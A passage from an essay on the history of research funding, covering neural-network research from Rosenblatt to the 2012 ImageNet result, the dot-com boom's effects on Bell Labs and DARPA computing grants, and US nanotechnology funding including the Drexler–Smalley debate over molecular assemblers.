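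Olazaran's method limits what his study can show about lost opportunities. He assumes that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific dispute ends, because the dispute itself settles what counts as superior. This assumption helps explain why people read so much into the book, but it leaves open whether neural networks would have succeeded with more money. His interviewees described a serious technical obstacle that researchers had failed to overcome for years.

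### Navy and ARPA money

Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office had funds of $40,000 to $50,000 in the 1960s, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never attracted funding on ARPA's scale. Denicoff explained this by saying that Rosenblatt was doing "traditional science" and did not promise a large practical pay-off.

Symbolic AI, like neural network research, was largely foundational at the time, and ARPA set its researchers few specific objectives. The agency was therefore choosing between two foundational approaches. Such a choice would not appear in figures that divide spending into basic and applied research, even if it left one approach with almost no funding.

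The sums are uncertain because they come from recollections. After Rosenblatt died in 1971, Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, said that Rosenblatt had a few years earlier received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants. O'Brien blamed the loss of these grants on the Mansfield Amendment, the 1969 law that required defense-funded research to have military relevance. Rosenblatt also studied memory in rats and searched for a way to detect planets around other stars, so O'Brien's figure may include grants for that work.

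The law cannot be the whole explanation, since Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Federal science funding had grown more slowly since about 1965. Rosenblatt also lacked a security clearance because he was involved in a peace movement, although the Navy had worked with him anyway.

### Back-propagation and the second decline

A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly far from the main AI centres. Back-propagation, the training method they needed, became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on it. Paul Werbos had worked out the core of the method in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but few people noticed.

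Back-propagation replaces the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the network's error, E. The program runs an example through the layers and compares the output with the right answer. It then works backwards through the network, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much each weight affects the error. Finally, it changes every weight w by

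Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this over many examples trains the intermediate layers as well as the last one.

An early demonstration was NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg gave it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. After about 12 hours of computing on 1,024 words, it was 95% accurate and scored 78% on further text from the same speaker. A commercial system with hand-written rules still performed better, but it took years to develop, while NETtalk took a summer.

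Interest then grew quickly. Olazaran reports that a neural network meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, while the largest conferences drew 1,500 people in 1987 and 2,200 in 1988. A DARPA study proposed spending $390 million over eight years, or about $49 million a year, and the manager who sponsored the study described the technology as "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months, or about $14 million a year, partly to compare neural networks with rival methods on tasks such as recognising military targets.

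Neural networks fell out of favour for a second time in the 1990s. This period is less well documented than the first, and much of the evidence comes from researchers' memories, such as those of reviewers rejecting papers because "neural network" was in the title. Hemmadi (2023), in *Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom*, describes the approach as "out of favour and funding" but gives no sums. Researchers also had good reasons to prefer other methods. Networks with many layers were still hard to train, and back-propagation could settle on a poor solution. Support vector machines, a rival way of classifying data, avoided that problem and often worked better on the small datasets then available.

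### The Canadian programme from 2004

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit with mostly public funding, had supported Hinton since the 1980s. Hinton has said that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. According to Sandusky's *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024), Canada's public research council for science and engineering also funded his work.

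In 2004 Hinton and his colleagues persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Mel Silverman, who recommended new programmes to CIFAR, was a physician and was less troubled by the field's poor reputation than a computer scientist might have been. The programme received about $10 million over ten years. Split equally among the 15 or so people at the founding meeting, the money would have come to less than $70,000 each a year, before deducting the cost of meetings.

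Early members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton. The programme, which did not have to deliver a product, aimed to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that could learn in similar ways.

An evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), the federal department that helps fund CIFAR, describes the institute's usual terms. Members stay at their own universities and meet two or three times a year. Programmes last at least five years, after which an outside panel reviews them for renewal. CIFAR's page for the programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, lists its first renewals in 2008 and 2014.

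In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way of training deep networks one layer at a time. The first layer learns patterns in unlabelled data, the second learns patterns in the first layer's output, and so on. A final round of training then adjusts the whole network. In 2009 Hinton's students built a network that identified the basic sounds of speech. Hemmadi reports that it outperformed anything companies had produced in three decades. BlackBerry's maker turned down the technology, but Google built it into its Android phones. By 2010 Google was also using LeCun's networks to blur faces in Street View, according to CIFAR's timeline, so companies were interested before the ImageNet result of 2012.

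It is harder to say how much of this CIFAR deserves credit for. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warned that other funders sponsored the researchers' main work and that most projects had joint funding. LeCun was working at Bell Labs, long before the programme began, when he developed the networks that Google used. Work elsewhere mattered too, and the C.D. Howe Institute (2025), a Canadian think tank, notes that many people think the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has received too little credit.

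The programme's clearest contribution was to bring scattered researchers together and train newcomers. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. Hinton told the University of Toronto that the small, unofficial meetings he held with Bengio, LeCun and others before an annual conference were "very important" because the researchers could discuss unpublished ideas there.

### Fashion or missing hardware

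In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a contest to identify objects in ImageNet photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The win set off a boom in neural networks, and it supports the view that they had mainly needed better computers and more data.

The network had about 60 million weights, over 3,000 times as many as NETtalk, and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. It ran on two graphics cards in a bedroom, according to Neuron Makers' *Breakthrough*, an online history. Researchers had no comparable set of labelled images before 2009, and graphics cards had become practical for such work only a few years before that. The network's main ideas dated from the 1980s. Its designers did not use the layer-by-layer training of 2006, but they did use some newer techniques from Hinton's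 group, so the intervening research was still useful.

Limited hardware is a weaker explanation for the 1970s. NETtalk had only about 18,000 weights, and the largest scientific computers of the late 1960s could do arithmetic at least as fast as the machine that trained it. Someone could have trained a network of that size by 1970 if they had known how. If more people had been working on the problem, someone might have discovered back-propagation earlier, or at least paid attention to Werbos's thesis.

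Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy, doubted that more money would have helped. He told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless before engineers could fit huge numbers of components on a chip. Yovits supported the research, so his doubts carry some weight, but he was thinking of special-purpose machines. Researchers could simulate a network on an ordinary computer without waiting for such chips. However, a computer that was powerful enough cost millions of dollars, and ARPA's favoured centres had dominated access to computing since the early days of AI, so Rosenblatt's lack of hardware was partly a result of his lack of funding.

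To help separate the two explanations, researchers could train networks today using only the computing power and data available to a well-funded laboratory in 1975 or 1995. If these networks performed poorly, more funding would probably have made little difference. Good performance would be harder to interpret, because modern researchers know techniques that their predecessors would have had to discover. Grant archives could show whether agencies rejected proposals to train multilayer networks or received hardly any.

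Neural network research held up better in Europe than in the United States during the 1970s, but Europe did not later dominate the field. This is some evidence against the funding explanation, although much of the European work concerned biology and psychology.

The evidence suggests that fashion may have delayed the field by several years between the mid-1970s and 1986, and that a lack of computing power and data explains most of the delay from about 1990 to 2012.

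### The neglected work that nobody remembers

Even if fashion did delay neural networks, this would not show that neglected research usually succeeds. Historians and funders study the years when neural networks had little funding because the approach eventually succeeded. They give much less attention to ideas that lost their funding and never recovered, and this survivorship bias makes neglected work look more promising than it is.

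In the 1960s Rosenblatt also tried to transfer learned behaviour between rats by injecting untrained animals with brain extracts from trained ones. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce such effects, the field faded, and few people now cite it as a reason to fund unfashionable science.

The same problem affects judgements about CIFAR. By 2017 the institute was running 14 programmes, and the federal department had given it $119 million over thirty years. Comparing the value of deep learning with the $10 million spent on one programme greatly exaggerates the return on that kind of funding, because CIFAR could not have known in 2004 which programme would succeed. To estimate how often neglected research succeeds, someone would need to list every approach that lost support in a given year and trace what became of each one.

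## The dot-com and telecoms boom, 1995–2006

Neural network research had little funding in the 1990s, even though money was pouring into computing as a whole. Netscape, which made an early web browser, sold shares to the public in August 1995. Over the next five years, investors put huge sums into internet start-ups and the telecoms companies that carried their traffic. The Nasdaq, the stock index that included most of the start-ups, peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002.

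DARPA and the telephone laboratory Bell Labs had paid for much of the research behind the boom, and both moved towards shorter-term work during this period. However, this shift began before the boom, and some of it had little to do with the boom or the bust.

### A warning at the height of the boom

In February 1999 the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee warned in *Information Technology Research* that federal computing research was too small and too focused on near-term problems. Half of its 26 members came from companies such as Intel and IBM. Another member, Robert Kahn, had wanted DARPA to fund general technology when the agency tied the Strategic Computing Program to military applications.

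Much of the government's money for computing research came from agencies with another job, such as defending the country. When budgets were tight, their managers favoured research that would soon help with that job. The committee called this "the correct local decision for each agency", but argued that together these decisions threatened the country's long-term welfare. The reasoning resembles Nelson's account of why companies neglect basic research. A better method for writing reliable software, for example, might help every agency a little but no single agency enough to justify the cost.

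The committee cited several signs that basic research was being neglected. DARPA's Information Technology Office spent less than $20 million on it, out of a budget of more than $200 million. A National Science Foundation competition drew over 850 full proposals for at most 75 awards, and researchers were spending more of their time applying for grants. The committee's industry members said companies could not fill the gap, because over 90% of the industry's research and development spending went to product development. These members had an interest in federal funding, since their companies benefited from the ideas and graduates that federal grants produced.

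Philip Webre, an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, published an independent check two months later. *Current Investments in Innovation in the Information Technology Sector* (Webre, 1999) compiled federal spending on computer science research up to 1996. The table below gives some of the figures, in millions of dollars, and the shares calculated from them.

| Year | All basic research | All applied research | Basic share | Defense Department, basic | National Science Foundation, basic |
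|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 131 | 171 | 43% | 40 | 44 |
| 1990 | 225 | 337 | 40% | 85 | 97 |
| 1993 | 284 | 552 | 34% | 112 | 118 |
| 1995 | 264 | 711 | 27% | 100 | 116 |
| 1996 | 361 | 757 | 32% | 67 | 231 |

Funding for basic research almost tripled in ten years and roughly doubled after inflation, but its share of the total fell, as it had in AI research during the 1980s. The Defense Department's funding for basic research also fell in absolute terms, by 40% between 1993 and 1996. The National Science Foundation more than made up for this loss by almost doubling its own basic research funding in a single year. Webre attributes the foundation's larger role to a federal programme in high-performance computing, though the sudden jump may partly reflect a change in how officials classified projects.

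These figures support the committee's claim about the balance of research better than its claim about the total. The committee said that inflation-adjusted funding in most critical areas had been flat or declining for nearly a decade. Webre found this pattern in electrical engineering but not in computer science. The committee also calculated that basic research might make up only 5% of the federal budget for information technology research and development, or about $75 million of roughly $1.5 billion. This is far below the $361 million that agencies reported for computer science in 1996, presumably because the committee used a much stricter definition of basic research.

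The basic share reached its lowest point in the table in 1995, the year Netscape went public, so the dot-com boom cannot have caused the fall. The committee blamed tight budgets, a stronger focus on each agency's mission and the difficulty of turning long-term research into products. During the 1990s, for example, DARPA began to judge all its computing research by how it benefited soldiers.

### What Congress gave

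The committee asked for an extra $472 million in fiscal 2000, with the annual increase rising to $1.37 billion by 2004. The Clinton administration requested $366 million. Congress approved $236 million, half of what the committee wanted, as Daukantas reported in *IT research is underfunded, president's board says*. Congress removed $70 million intended for the Energy Department and gave the National Science Foundation $126 million, $20 million less than the foundation had sought.

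Even so, the budget grew by about 17% in a year, and the boom had strengthened the case for the increase. The committee argued that computing and communications businesses had produced a third of the growth in American output since 1992, and that their success depended on basic research done more than a decade earlier. One member, Steven Wallach, complained that such an important industry received only one in every 75 federal research dollars.

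Foundational research therefore probably gained some of the $236 million because of the boom. It is hard to say how much, because not all of the increase went to foundational work. The committee's own request included $90 million for buying powerful computers.

### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. The National Research Council, in *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), explains that most of AT&T's local telephone companies paid for the laboratory through a levy on their revenue, which state regulators approved. Customers covered the cost in their monthly bills, and no competitor could offer cheaper calls by doing without a laboratory.

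AT&T also had an incentive to spend. According to Rob Calderbank, a mathematician who commented on the system in 2003, regulators guaranteed the company a return on what it invested, so investing more brought greater returns. AT&T had uses for research in everything from raw materials to nationwide networks, which made it the kind of company Nelson expected to support basic science. The system lasted almost six decades and paid for the invention of the transistor and for information theory, the mathematics of how much data a channel can carry.

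The monopoly also had drawbacks. For a long time, AT&T prevented customers from connecting other companies' equipment to its lines, and it was slow to adopt some of its own laboratory's inventions. The National Research Council did not recommend a return to the old system.

A government antitrust case broke up AT&T in 1984. The new regional telephone companies stopped supporting Bell Labs and set up a joint laboratory, Bellcore, which they later sold. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs but faced growing competition from MCI and Sprint for long-distance calls. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies. Lucent took the Bell Labs name and most of the researchers, while about a quarter moved to a new laboratory at AT&T.

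### Competition, boom and bust at Bell Labs

AT&T's loss of its monopoly did not immediately reduce the number of researchers. The National Research Council reproduces communications scholar Michael Noll's counts of researchers at all the companies descended from the old AT&T. *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (Feder, 2001) gives figures for Bell Labs alone.

| Group | Before the break-up | Late 1990s | 2001 |
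|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at AT&T and its successors | 1,200 (1981) | 1,920 (1997) | 1,570 |
| All researchers at Bell Labs | 1,200 (1981) | about 1,200 (1999) | about 600 |
| Basic physical science staff at Bell Labs | 300–400 (late 1970s) | about 110 | about 60 |

The number of researchers at the companies grew by 60% between 1981 and 1997. Their spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, but consumer prices almost doubled over the same period, so real spending rose little or not at all.

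*Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication* (Noll, 2003) summarises a meeting of research leaders, most of whom had worked at Bell Labs or its successors. They thought that there were about as many researchers as before the break-up, but that the work had moved from questions the researchers chose themselves to short-term applications. They blamed restructuring, competition and the industry's poor finances. Their judgement is informed, but they were obviously attached to the old laboratory and were arguing for government money.

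Bell Labs lost between 240 and 340 basic physical scientists from the late 1970s to 2001, roughly four-fifths of them before the bust. Competition is the most likely main cause, because a company that can lose customers to cheaper rivals has more trouble paying for research that may help everyone in twenty years. But the break-up of AT&T can't be the whole explanation, because IBM also cut back its fundamental physics research and the laboratories at Xerox and General Electric were shrinking, though no court had broken up those companies. Some of the Bell Labs physicists may also have moved to AT&T's new laboratory in 1996, so part of the decline may be a transfer.

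The boom seems to have helped research at Bell Labs for a while. Feder reports that the lab lost more people when Lucent became independent, but that its research in the physical sciences later made a comeback. At the time, Lucent was selling equipment to fast-growing telecoms companies and could afford a large laboratory.

After the bust, Lucent lost $11.9 billion in fiscal 2002 and cut research and development spending by 34%, to $2.3 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*. Revenue fell even faster, so the share spent on research and development rose from 16% to 19%. The number of long-term researchers fell from 1,000 in 1999 to 500 in late 2002, according to the same article.

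Spin-offs explain part of this drop. Lucent was separating its chip and optical component business into a new company, Agere, which took about 275 Bell Labs scientists. Agere soon laid off about a third of its workforce, including many of those scientists. The people who kept their jobs lost colleagues they had relied on. Philip Platzman, a theoretical physicist who had been at Bell Labs for 41 years, told Feder that he had almost nobody left down the hall to talk to about fibre optics.

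Measuring job losses from the peak of the boom exaggerates the harm, because some of those jobs would not have existed without the boom. The boom and the bust roughly cancelled each other out in researcher numbers if Noll's participants were right that there were about as many researchers in 2003 as before the break-up, but the shift towards short-term work remained.

### What is left of Bell Labs

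Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Two years later, *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (Feder, 2008) found only a few scientists still doing fundamental physics there. Dick Slusher, who had spent 41 years at the laboratory, recalled that for three decades researchers were told to do good physics. Later, managers asked them to help the company, and then to find projects that outsiders would pay for. The head of research replied that about 20% of his 850 staff still did "undirected research". That would be about 170 people, mostly in fields closer to the business, such as optics, networking and computer science.

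The Finnish telecoms company Nokia has owned Bell Labs since 2016. The laboratory's current size is in dispute. Marcus Weldon, its president until 2021, estimated in August 2026 that the staff had fallen to about half of the 1,200 who worked there during his tenure. He based this on what he could see on LinkedIn, according to The Mobile Network's *Nokia rejects criticism from former Bell Labs President* (2026). The same article cites a 2025 report of 1,000 staff at the New Jersey headquarters alone. Nokia told the trade press that Bell Labs remained "deeply important" but would not give figures.

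In June 2026 Nokia also announced that it would combine its longer-term network research group with its AI and software group, according to Converge Digest. Bell Labs now works on AI models for physical systems, communications in space, and networks for AI and the next generation of mobile phones (Fierce Network, *Nokia defends Bell Labs future after ex-chief blasts cuts*). Nokia has set up a studio to turn Bell Labs research into start-ups (Heim, 2025, *Nokia helped build the mobile world*). The American staff will leave their historic site at Murray Hill for a smaller building by 2028.

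The laboratory might have shrunk even without an AI boom, since Nokia announced in 2023 that it would cut up to 14,000 jobs across the company. Most of the laboratory's basic physics research had already disappeared by 2008, before AI hype could have displaced it.

### DARPA's university grants after 2001

The advisory committee had noted in 1999 that DARPA's new leaders planned to return to longer-term research. Instead, the agency's support for university computing research fell sharply after 2001, when its director changed again. *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (House Committee on Science, 2005) includes figures that DARPA compiled at the request of Congress. The agency's total spending on computer science rose from $546 million in fiscal 2001 to $583 million in fiscal 2004, but the amount going to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, a drop of 43%.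 The universities' share fell from 39% to 21%.

The figures are inexact because DARPA does not organise its budget by scientific field, so its staff had to decide project by project what counted as computer science. IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* reports that they left out classified university work and grants in which a university was a subcontractor. The Computing Research Policy Blog pointed out that DARPA had no university figures from before fiscal 2001, so the series starts too late to show whether 2001 was an unusually good year. Data from the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and other research groups, partly fill the gap by showing that DARPA's share of research funding at leading departments roughly halved between fiscal 1999 and 2004. The fall was therefore real, though its exact size is uncertain.

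DARPA gave the Senate five reasons, which Harsha (2005) lists in *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus*:

- its supercomputing programme had moved from pure research to building machines
- it was funding much less unclassified research on information security
- Congress had ended a controversial programme for finding terrorists by searching large databases
- its work on intelligent software had moved from research to integration
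- classified computing research had grown, and universities received none of that money

University grants for information security fell from $20 million to $4 million, and the cancelled programme had given universities about $11 million a year. Together, these cuts account for about $27 million of the $91 million fall. Much of the rest probably came from the moves to building supercomputers and integrating software, which were shifts from research to development.

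Harsha, of the Computing Research Association, saw DARPA's answer as an admission that its unclassified computing work had become more short-term. This reading is reasonable for the supercomputing and software programmes, but not for the programme that Congress cancelled. The classified work could have been long-term or short-term. Researchers also complained that DARPA now reviewed projects every 12 to 18 months to decide whether to continue them, which is a short time for foundational work. The agency's director, Anthony Tether, gave a different explanation at a hearing in May 2005, saying that DARPA now favoured multidisciplinary projects.

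None of DARPA's reasons for the cuts involved the dot-com boom or bust. The growth of secrecy fits the period after the attacks of September 2001 much better. However, computing applications to the National Science Foundation doubled in four years and their success rate fell sharply, which the House committee thought might be partly due to DARPA's withdrawal. The foundation uses panels of other scientists to review proposals, and they tend to be more cautious than DARPA's programme managers, so its grants might not have supported the same research even if they had replaced all the lost money.

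### People who left for start-ups

During the boom, many people worried that start-ups would take the professors and doctoral students expected to do the next generation of research. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for example, interrupted their doctorates at Stanford to found Google in 1998. But there are few good counts of how many researchers left, and neither that number nor what they would otherwise have done can be inferred from a few famous founders.

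The available evidence on whether the boom drew researchers out of universities is indirect. Webre reports that venture capitalists invested $6.9 billion in information technology companies in 1997, several times what the main federal computing programmes spent, so start-ups had the money to hire researchers. The advisory committee's industry members said a shortage of skilled workers made it hard for companies to expand research even when they could afford it. The shortage could have raised salaries and pulled people out of universities, but it could also have attracted more students into computing.

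Founding a company did not always mean leaving research. Tom Leighton, a mathematician at MIT, used his work on algorithms to reduce internet congestion and co-founded Akamai to sell the result. He was still a professor when he testified to Congress in 2005, although his title does not show how much time he had left for theory.

After the bust, some researchers left industry for universities. Federico Capasso, who had led physical research at Bell Labs, went to Harvard in 2003, and Slusher later moved to the Georgia Institute of Technology. Both departures would appear as losses in a count of industrial researchers, although the two physicists had only changed employers. Measuring the boom's effect on talent would require following whole groups of students and professors from before 1995 until several years after the crash.

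### Unused fibre and lost research teams

Some economists argue that this kind of accounting misses the main benefit of a bubble. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez traces a pattern back to the canals and railways, in which investors rush into a new technology and build far more than customers will pay for. When prices crash, the investors lose their money but the infrastructure remains, and the rest of the economy can use it cheaply for decades.

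Optical fibre is the standard example from the dot-com years. At the time of Noll's 2003 workshop, people commonly said that at least 90% of the potential capacity of American fibre networks was unused. Cheap capacity later helped make services such as online video possible. American universities also used spare fibre to build National LambdaRail, a network for scientific work and experiments on networking itself.

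The argument applies less well to research teams. An unused cable needs little attention, and a new owner can buy it from a bankrupt company and switch it on years later. Nobody can do the same with a disbanded research team, because researchers need salaries every month and much of what they know about a problem is never written down. Stan Williams, who had worked at Bell Labs before joining Hewlett-Packard, compared dividing a laboratory to pulling apart spaghetti, which always breaks some of the noodles. Still, published results and trained people survive a crash.

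Calderbank suggested that overinvestment in fibre might have helped turn basic network connections into a commodity, with profit margins too low to pay for much long-term research. If so, the low prices that helped internet users hurt the companies that funded telecoms laboratories. Bell Labs had just developed a router that used 256 tiny mirrors to steer light between fibres, but Lucent shelved it because telecoms companies had stopped buying expensive new equipment.

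The investor and economist William Janeway also defends bubbles, but he does not expect them to pay for foundational research. In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), he argues that governments have usually funded the early science, while speculators paid to deploy the technology at scale before anyone knew what it was worth. According to the social-bubble hypothesis, shared enthusiasm can also get people to fund risky research. The dot-com boom fits Janeway's account better. Government money had supported the early internet, and telephone customers had paid for much of the science behind fibre optics, long before investors took an interest. If that is the usual order, a boom can make good use of earlier research, but the research for the next boom still needs funders willing to wait.

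## Nanotechnology funding after 2000

In January 2000, the Clinton administration announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative that it said would lead to "the next industrial revolution". According to Gallo (2009), the government's promises assumed that spending on basic research benefits society and that nanotechnology would change life as much as the Industrial Revolution had. Officials were using hype to raise money for basic science, unlike in the Strategic Computing Program, which had three military applications. But the initiative largely left out molecular manufacturing, which was what Eric Drexler meant by "nanotechnology" when he popularised the word.

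### What the word meant

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it earlier for very precise machining of surfaces. Drexler described "molecular assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond. He thought assemblers could make almost anything, including more assemblers, and warned that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth.

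Funding agencies adopted a definition of nanotechnology based on size. The initiative's latest annual report, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), defines it as understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can behave in unusual ways. Some become more reactive or change colour. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.

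This definition covers computer chips, some sunscreens, drug-carrying particles and much ordinary chemistry. It would also cover an assembler, but an agency could spend billions on nanotechnology without trying to build one. As others adopted the word, Drexler renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

### The budgets and the 2003 Act

The National Nanotechnology Initiative has no research fund of its own. Each agency decides how much of its spending counts as nanotechnology, and officials add up the amounts. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, notes in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* that federal agencies had funded nanoscale research for more than a decade before 2000. Some of the first year's total therefore went to work that predated the initiative.

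Annual funding for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative rose from $464 million in 2001 to $1.9 billion in 2010, then fell to about $1.5 billion in 2015. By 2024 it had reached $2.25 billion, but after adjusting for consumer prices this was almost a fifth below the 2010 peak.

The U.S. 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act (2003) gave part of the programme a basis in law. It authorised spending by five agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, but did not cover the Pentagon or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The authorisations ran out in 2008, and over the next seven years Congress passed none of the bills to renew them. Agencies kept funding nanotechnology from their ordinary budgets.

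According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Nanotechnology Initiative mainly aims to gain fundamental knowledge through basic research. Some companies complained that it did too much basic research and too little to get results out of the laboratory. Foundational research is still the largest funding category in the latest figures.

| Fiscal year | Total | Foundational research | Applications, devices and systems | Infrastructure and instruments | Foundational share |
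|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | 2,248 | 1,060 | 857 | 251 | 47% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 | 985 | 814 | 250 | 46% |
| 2026 (White House request) | 1,449 | 717 | 496 | 212 | 49% |

Applications' share of funding nevertheless rose from under 24% in 2016 to over 38% in 2024. If the 2016 total was close to the $1.5 billion the White House requested, spending on applications more than doubled, while spending on everything else grew by about a fifth. Consumer prices rose by about 30% over the same period, so spending outside applications seems to have fallen slightly in real terms, although it includes buildings, instruments and education as well as foundational research.

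The categories are not very reliable. In 2024 the Pentagon classed 80% of its nanotechnology spending as foundational, while NIH classed 19% of its spending that way. Differences in the research seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. NIH may count any study connected with a disease as an application. Since NIH accounts for about two-thirds of all spending on applications, growth in NIH's spending alone could raise the applications share even if no researcher changed direction.

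Foundational research's share of nanotechnology funding can also be misleading. Under the 2026 request, that share would rise by three percentage points, but the amount would fall by 27% in a year. The National Science Foundation's funding for foundational nanotechnology research would fall by 71%, from $257 million to $75 million, while the Pentagon's would rise by 19%. A year earlier, under a different president, the White House had requested a record $2.2 billion for nanotechnology. The 2026 figures are proposals to Congress, not actual spending, and a general attempt to cut science budgets explains the proposed cuts better than disappointment with nanotechnology does.

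### The exchange between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a cage-shaped form of carbon. He campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme and said Drexler's book had started his interest in the subject. But in 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible. Controlling a reaction would require a separate "finger" for each atom involved, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they were moving.

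Drexler replied with an open letter in April 2003. That December, in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), the editor Rudy Baum introduced the letter and the three that followed.

In his first letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a design nobody had proposed. He argued that an assembler would not need fingers because it would position whole reactive molecules, not individual atoms. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers. Drexler asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing.

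Smalley answered that larger building blocks would make the problem worse, because each contains several atoms that could go astray during a reaction. On the comparison with enzymes, he argued that an assembler that used them would need water and could not make anything unstable in water. Living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. If the assembler did not use water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

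Drexler's second letter rejected both options. He proposed something closer to a tiny factory, with computers, conveyors and positioning devices but no enzymes or living cells. Chemists normally rely on random motion in a liquid to bring molecules together. A machine would instead move them into position and keep other molecules away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. It would not have to hold each atom separately, because atoms stay bonded to their neighbours as molecules react. He argued that each device could perform millions of reliable steps a second with well-chosen ingredients. He cited his 1992 book *Nanosystems* for the calculations and again asked for a review.

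Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that two molecules pushed together will usually react, but seldom in the way the builder wants, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through many possible arrangements. Guiding them would require something like an enzyme, which raised the problem of water again. He suspected that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work through positioning alone. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children, after reading school essays in which nearly half the pupils assumed that self-copying robots were possible.

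Smalley and Drexler's scientific disagreement was about how many useful reactions a machine could control through position alone. Smalley first argued that the fingers such a machine would need were impossible. By the end, he argued instead that too few reactions could be controlled this way, which is more plausible but has to be tested by experiment. Drexler had calculations and biological comparisons, but no working device and too few demonstrated reactions to build one.

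### The study that Congress ordered

The 2003 Act became law two days after the exchange appeared. It required the National Research Council to conduct a one-time study to determine the "technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices, which was not the study Drexler wanted. Drexler's supporters have said that an earlier version of the bill named molecular manufacturing and that industry lobbying led to the change. The text of the law does not show why Congress chose this wording.

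The wording mattered because self-assembly is a different process. Molecules in a liquid bump into one another at random, with no machine to put them in place, and the combinations that bind most strongly last longest and become common. Ice crystals form this way, and the parts of a bacterial ribosome will assemble themselves in a test tube.

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) therefore had an easy answer to the legal question. Manufacturers already used self-assembly to make materials such as membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors. But the process has no way to correct mistakes. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the product, the chance of success is

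P = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one step in 10,000 fails, a product that takes 1,000 steps comes out right about 90% of the time, and one that takes 100,000 steps comes out right about once in 22,000 attempts. Complicated products would need machinery to sort parts, guide them or repair errors.

After holding a workshop with outside experts in February 2005, the committee decided to consider such machinery as well. Drexler thus received part of the review of molecular manufacturing that he had requested, though it appeared in one chapter of a broader report and Congress had not mandated it.

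The committee found that the arguments for the idea used accepted science, and it did not call the idea impossible. It described experiments that had achieved small parts of what Drexler wanted. In 2000, researchers used the tip of a microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and in 2004 an Australian group placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These experiments were slow and extremely difficult, and the committee thought they fell vastly short of a factory.

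The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems might eventually reach, or the best way to develop them. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it with tools that did not yet exist. The committee said the work did not yet amount to a research plan and compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket. It suggested proof-of-principle studies and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations connected to the long-term vision.

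The Foresight Institute read the National Academies report as encouragement in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Drexler had co-founded the institute, so it had reason to read the report favourably. The committee did recommend experiments, but not a large engineering programme of the kind Drexler had called for.

### A threat to the budget or a weak proposal

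One explanation for the lack of a programme is that the field's leaders excluded its founding idea to protect their funding. Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. In his open letter, Drexler quoted Smalley as saying, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology."

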